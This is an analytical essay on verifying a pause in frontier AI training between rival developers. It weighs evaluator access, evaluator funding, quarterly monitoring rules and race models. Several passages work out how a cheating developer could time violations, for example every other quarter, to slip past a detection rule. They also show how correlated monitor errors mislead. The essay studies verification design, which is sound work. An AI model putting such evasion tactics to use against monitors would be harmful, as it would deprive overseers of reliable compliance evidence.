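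Every added check exposes secrets to more people. To repeat a piece of training, an inspector needs the model and some of its data, or a computer that both sides trust to handle them and delete them afterwards. Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained either time. An organisation with embedded teams at several leading developers would be a more attractive target.

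The small number of qualified evaluators creates another risk. If METR misunderstood how one company schedules its jobs, it might make the same mistake at a second company. A developer could also replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one, since Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. According to RBC-Ukraine, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

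A clean report can also create false confidence. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will struggle to read everything they receive. He is probably right about a full audit, but checking a pause is a much smaller task, especially if the evaluators can focus on the largest computing jobs. They would still need to know that the list of jobs was complete.

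The harm comes from overestimating how much the evaluators would find. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is cheating, and the evaluators then report no violation. If they would find 90% of violations, the chance that B is cheating falls to about 2%. If their limited access lets them find only 30%, it falls to about 15%. If A assumes 90% when the true rate is 30%, it will underestimate the chance of cheating by a factor of about six. It might then relax its precautions or overlook a later warning that it would otherwise have taken seriously.

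### Who should pay for better evidence

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It argues that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess or depend on them financially or operationally. That position is hard to reconcile with having those companies pay for the work.

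Developers that intend to keep to a pause have good reason to contribute, and they could reduce the conflict of interest by paying into a common fund that none of them controls. But each may hope that the others will pay, because a method that works on one developer's chips will usually help monitor its competitors' chips too.

Governments could fund evaluators that don't need a developer's approval to survive, as well as test data centres where one team tries to hide a training run and another tries to find it. These tests would help fill the gaps in the table of hardware checks. They would be useful even without a pause, because governments also want to know where exported chips are and who is using them.

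Money for sensors would not answer the more basic objection that nobody can measure AI progress well enough to control its pace. The employees who signed the July letter conceded that the tools to do so did not yet exist. An agreement to slow progress would require measuring the capability of each developer's best model, released or not. Developers could disagree about which tests to use, and a company could hide part of a model's ability by testing it badly.

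The objection is weaker against a pause on training runs above a fixed size, because inspectors can count chip-hours without judging how capable the resulting model is. But the right limit is then hard to choose, because a developer may improve its models through better training methods or through many small runs that the pause allows. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model each year, then after one year a fixed limit would allow a model that had previously needed a run twice that size. The developers would have to halve the limit to keep the same restriction, and they would need some evidence about each other's methods to know that halving it was right.

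## A pause between two developers, worked with numbers

Suppose A and B have both stopped large training runs, and once a quarter a monitor reports to A on whether B has kept its promise. A can resume training after one bad report, or wait for two in a row. Under either rule, how long A stays paused depends on how often bad reports arrive.

The rates below are illustrative. Each quarter, the monitor raises a false alarm against an honest B with probability 1/8 (the error rate in several of the laboratory games) or 1/16. If B is training, a good monitor detects it with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.3.

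### One bad report or two in a row

If each report is bad with probability q, A waits 1/q quarters on average for the first one. To get two in a row, A has to wait for a bad report and then see whether the next is also bad. Each attempt takes 1/q + 1 quarters on average and succeeds with probability q, so A needs 1/q attempts on average. The expected wait is therefore (1/q + 1)/q, or 1/q + 1/q².

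| What B does | Chance of a bad report (q) | Quarters until one bad report | Quarters until two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, more false alarms | 1/8 | 8 | 72 |
| Complies, fewer false alarms | 1/16 | 16 | 272 |
| Always cheats, good monitor | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| Always cheats, weak monitor | 0.3 | 3.3 | 14.4 |

At the higher false-alarm rate, a developer that resumes after one bad report will wrongly end an honest pause after two years on average. If it waits for two in a row, the pause lasts 18 years on average. Halving the false-alarm rate but still resuming after one bad report would extend the average only from two years to four. Actual durations vary widely around these averages. Within the first two years, the strict rule has a 66% chance of ending the honest pause, compared with 10% for the lenient rule.

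This patience adds 1/q² quarters of waiting when B cheats. With a good monitor, the delay is less than five months and does little harm. With a weak one, it is almost three years, and leniency becomes dangerous because B can train during that time while A stands still.

Better detection also helps a patient developer more. Raising the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.8 shortens the wait by about two quarters under the strict rule and by almost twelve under the lenient one.

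### A rival that cheats every other quarter

If B knows A's rule, it could train in every other quarter, like the alternator that exploits tit-for-two-tats. A would then get two bad reports in a row only if the monitor caught one violation and also raised a false alarm in the quarter before or after it.

With a good monitor and a false-alarm rate of 1/8, this takes 17 quarters on average, compared with 2.8 for a B that always cheats. B would have trained in about half of those 17 quarters. Fewer errors help this cheater, as in the laboratory game, and at a false-alarm rate of 1/16 it lasts more than 33 quarters.

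A can close this gap by counting bad reports over a longer period and resuming after any two bad reports within four consecutive quarters. If B is honest and the false-alarm rate is 1/8, the chance of at least two bad reports in four quarters is 1 − (7/8)⁴ − 4 × (1/8) × (7/8)³, or about 0.08. The alternating cheater breaks the pause in two of the four quarters. It triggers the rule with probability 0.72 under a good monitor, mostly because the monitor catches both violations, but with probability only 0.20 under a weak one.

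Each new report completes another four-quarter window, so A checks the rule every quarter. The next table gives the average number of quarters until A resumes, with a false-alarm rate of 1/8 throughout.

| What B does | After one bad report | After two in a row | After two in any four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 8 | 72 | 32 |
| Always cheats, good monitor | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Always cheats, weak monitor | 3.3 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
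| Cheats every other quarter, good monitor | 1.5 | 17 | 4.1 |
| Cheats every other quarter, weak monitor | 4.4 | 33 | 14 |

With a good monitor, the four-quarter rule stops the alternating cheater after about a year. But A will wrongly accuse an honest B after an average of eight years instead of 18, which is still four times as long as under the strict rule. B could adapt again by cheating in only one quarter out of four. It would then trigger the rule in a given window with probability 0.27, but would have half as much time for forbidden training as the alternating cheater. With a weak monitor, A would need more than three years to respond to the alternating cheater even under the four-quarter rule, so A would still need better detection.

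### When both reports come from the same faulty method

These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is wrong if the monitor keeps mistaking the same permitted work for training.

If a false alarm starts with probability 1/8, as before, but recurs in the following quarter with probability 0.8, an honest B will receive two bad reports in a row after 11 quarters on average, instead of 72. The first bad report takes eight quarters on average, so waiting for two in a row gives B only three more quarters.

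A also learns much less from the second report. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 10% chance that B is cheating all the time. With a good monitor, a bad report is 6.4 times as likely if B is cheating (0.8 divided by 1/8), so the first one raises A's estimate to 42%. If errors are independent, a second bad report raises it to 82%. But if one false alarm is followed by another with probability 0.8, a second bad report is just as likely from an honest B as from a cheating one. A's estimate then stays at 42%, so A would be retaliating against a rival that was probably innocent.

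Missed violations can persist in the same way. A detection rate of 0.3 might mean the monitor has a 30% chance of catching B each quarter, but it might also mean the monitor can see only three in ten of the places where B could train. In that case, if B picks its site at random, it has a 70% chance of never being seen, however long A waits.

A lenient developer should therefore get its second signal from a different source. If the first signal was a power reading, A could send an inspector to read the job logs. The second source doesn't have to catch every violation, as long as it rarely confirms a false alarm. Suppose an inspection finds half of real violations and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms. If it confirms the first report, A's estimate rises from 42% to 95%. If it finds nothing, the estimate falls only to 27%, so A would have reason to keep looking. An inspection may also take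 weeks, whereas waiting for the next quarterly report takes three months.

### When each undetected quarter adds to a lasting lead

In most of the laboratory games, the victim lost one round's payoff by overlooking a defection, but a model that B trains in secret is still useful to B after the training stops.

The effect on A's decision can be large. Suppose A puts the chance of cheating at 42% after its first bad report from the good monitor. If A waits for two bad reports in a row and B is cheating, B gets another 1.6 quarters of training on average. If B is honest, the next report has a 7/8 chance of clearing it. If we ignore later false alarms, waiting is worthwhile if wrongly ending the pause would be at least 1.3 times as bad for A as one quarter of cheating by B. With the weak monitor, the first bad report raises A's estimate only to 21%, but waiting would give B another 11 quarters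 of training on average if it is cheating. Wrongly ending the pause would then have to be at least 3.4 times as bad as a quarter of cheating for waiting to be worthwhile.

Now suppose the advantage B gains by cheating for one quarter harms A equally in that quarter and in each of the next seven. Each quarter of cheating then does eight times the damage, and the two thresholds rise to about 10 and 27. Wrongly ending the pause may also do lasting damage, which would justify more patience, so A has to compare the long-run harm from both.

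A lead could also grow too large for A to answer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause AI development while one is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work. If it secretly resumes, it has less to learn from the leader as it closes the gap, so in Gan's illustrative calibration it needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster, taking 8.61 months if it starts after one year of the pause and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

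Only three quarterly reports arrive before the follower catches up if it starts cheating at the start of the pause, two if it starts after one year, and one if it starts after two years. The table shows the chance that A, as the leader, responds in time, assuming that B starts cheating at the beginning of a quarter and that A can restart immediately.

| When B starts cheating | Good monitor, one bad report | Good monitor, two in a row | Weak monitor, one bad report | Weak monitor, two in a row |
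|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 99% | 77% | 66% | 15% |
| After one year | 96% | 64% | 51% | 9% |
| After two years | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

After two years, a developer that waits for two quarterly reports can't respond in time, even with a perfect monitor. The same rule suited the start of the pause, and neither side's models have changed since then.

Gan's payoffs also suggest roughly how high these chances must be to deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 from a kept agreement, 3.2 from cheating without an answer and 1.0 from an open race. If the rival responds in time with probability x, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2x on average, which falls to 2.5 when x is about 32%. By that standard, waiting for two bad reports in a row is enough with a good monitor for at least the first year, but never with a weak one. The strict rule is enough with a weak monitor at first but falls just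 short after two years. A 32% chance of a timely response is not very reassuring, however, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

With more frequent reports, A could again afford to wait for two bad reports in a row before responding. If the good monitor reported every month with the same accuracy, five reports would arrive within 5.74 months, and A would have a 94% chance of getting two bad ones in a row if its rival were cheating. False alarms would also come faster, so an honest pause would last six years on average instead of 18. A month's data might be less accurate than a quarter's, so A would need to check that the monitor was still as accurate when reporting monthly.

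There is less time to detect a violation when the rivals are nearly equal. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months if it broke the pause, even at the start. Only one quarterly report would arrive before then. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the one in the main example.

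The cost of monitoring can also determine how long a pause lasts. As the time to respond shrinks, the two countries need more intensive monitoring, until monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, near the end of the planned three-year pause, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

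These dates depend heavily on assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and assumed that every finding of a violation is true. False findings could make agreement harder. The model also counts being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. Yet even if the leader stayed paused for the full three years while the follower cheated from the beginning, the leader would still be first to build an AI that surpasses human experts in every field, so the follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it before then. More generally, a fixed gap in capability can hide the fact that the time to respond is shrinking, and this requires only that computing power keep growing during the pause.

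A growing lead may also change how the trailing developer behaves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race that lasted at least five rounds. Choosing "Safe" moved a player forward one step, while "Unsafe" moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it.

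The evidence for this is suggestive. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether the size of the risk and players' attitudes to risk affected their choices, and found support for neither. They looked at opponents' moves and race positions afterwards. An opponent's last move had a robust effect, but race position had a weaker one that was significant only in some versions of the analysis. If developers behave similarly, A may find it hardest to be patient with a bad report when it already believes it is losing.

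### Why seeing a rival's progress can raise the risk

In two models of technology races, rivals can become more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities, whereas the analysis so far suggests that A should want better information about B.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

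Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1. When μ is 2, the teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team could gain by giving up safety altogether.

| Range of capability (μ) | Disaster risk, nobody's known | Disaster risk, only own known | Disaster risk, everyone's known |
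|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead at an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any safer, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team feels secure enough to be careful even if its rival is just behind. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak. As the range of capability grows, that becomes unlikely faster than a close race does.

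The result can reverse when the rivals are less hostile. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the formulas give a disaster risk of 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when teams know only their own. If μ is 2, public capabilities are again riskier, at 23% versus 19%.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption, so a small lead makes winning more likely but not certain. The effect of a lead depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. If one state's net performance (its capability minus its safety) exceeds the other's by k, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.1, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1 and 73% when m is 10.

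In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. Below that, public information is safer. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and states that discover they are close have less reason to cut corners because doing so is less likely to win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and high near the end.

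Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. The United States built up rapidly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this buildup. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the satellite Sputnik showed the United States that a close rival was ahead and prompted it to speed up its own programme. These are a few chosen cases with many other causes, so they show how the model's mechanisms might work but don't test them.

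Tan (2025) also worries about the end of a race, arguing in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that verifying research slows the race during development but adds instability when one side is close to breaking out. In Tan's model, a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, so fear of a catastrophe gives neither side a reason to let the other go first. In Gan's game, by contrast, a lower risk of catastrophe accounts for more than half of each country's gain from cooperating. The main difference is that Tan assumes the rival is already racing, while Gan's countries can still agree to stop. A false alarm that convinced A that B was racing could therefore remove one of A's main reasons for restraint.

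### Verifying compliance without revealing capability

In both race models about information, players learn how capable their rivals are, but they have no agreement to pause. The results are therefore a reason to be careful about sharing test scores, research methods or progress towards the next model, but not evidence against checking whether a developer has started a forbidden run. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can have a different effect when agreements are possible, because states can make their behaviour depend on each other's. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

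Information about capability could still do harm if a pause collapsed. Suppose A's inspectors learned that B was only weeks behind. Neither developer could use that knowledge to win while both stayed paused. But if a false alarm ended the pause, A would know it was in a close race, which is when public information is most dangerous. An inspector could reduce this risk by reporting only whether B had exceeded the agreed limit on training.

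The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely. An inspector who accounts for all of B's chips learns how much computing power B has. To decide how many bad reports to overlook, A needs some idea of how quickly B could catch up. One solution is to give each side's figures to a shared evaluator, which would tell both developers only how soon they must respond to a bad report. The developers could still learn something from that deadline, since a shorter one would suggest a closer race.

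The developers could avoid this by fixing a schedule before the pause begins. They would base it on a cautious estimate of how fast either could catch up. For example, they might use quarterly reports and wait for a second signal during the first year, then switch to monthly reports and a deadline of a few weeks for the second check. Because the schedule would not depend on what inspectors found later, a tighter deadline would reveal nothing new about either side's progress.
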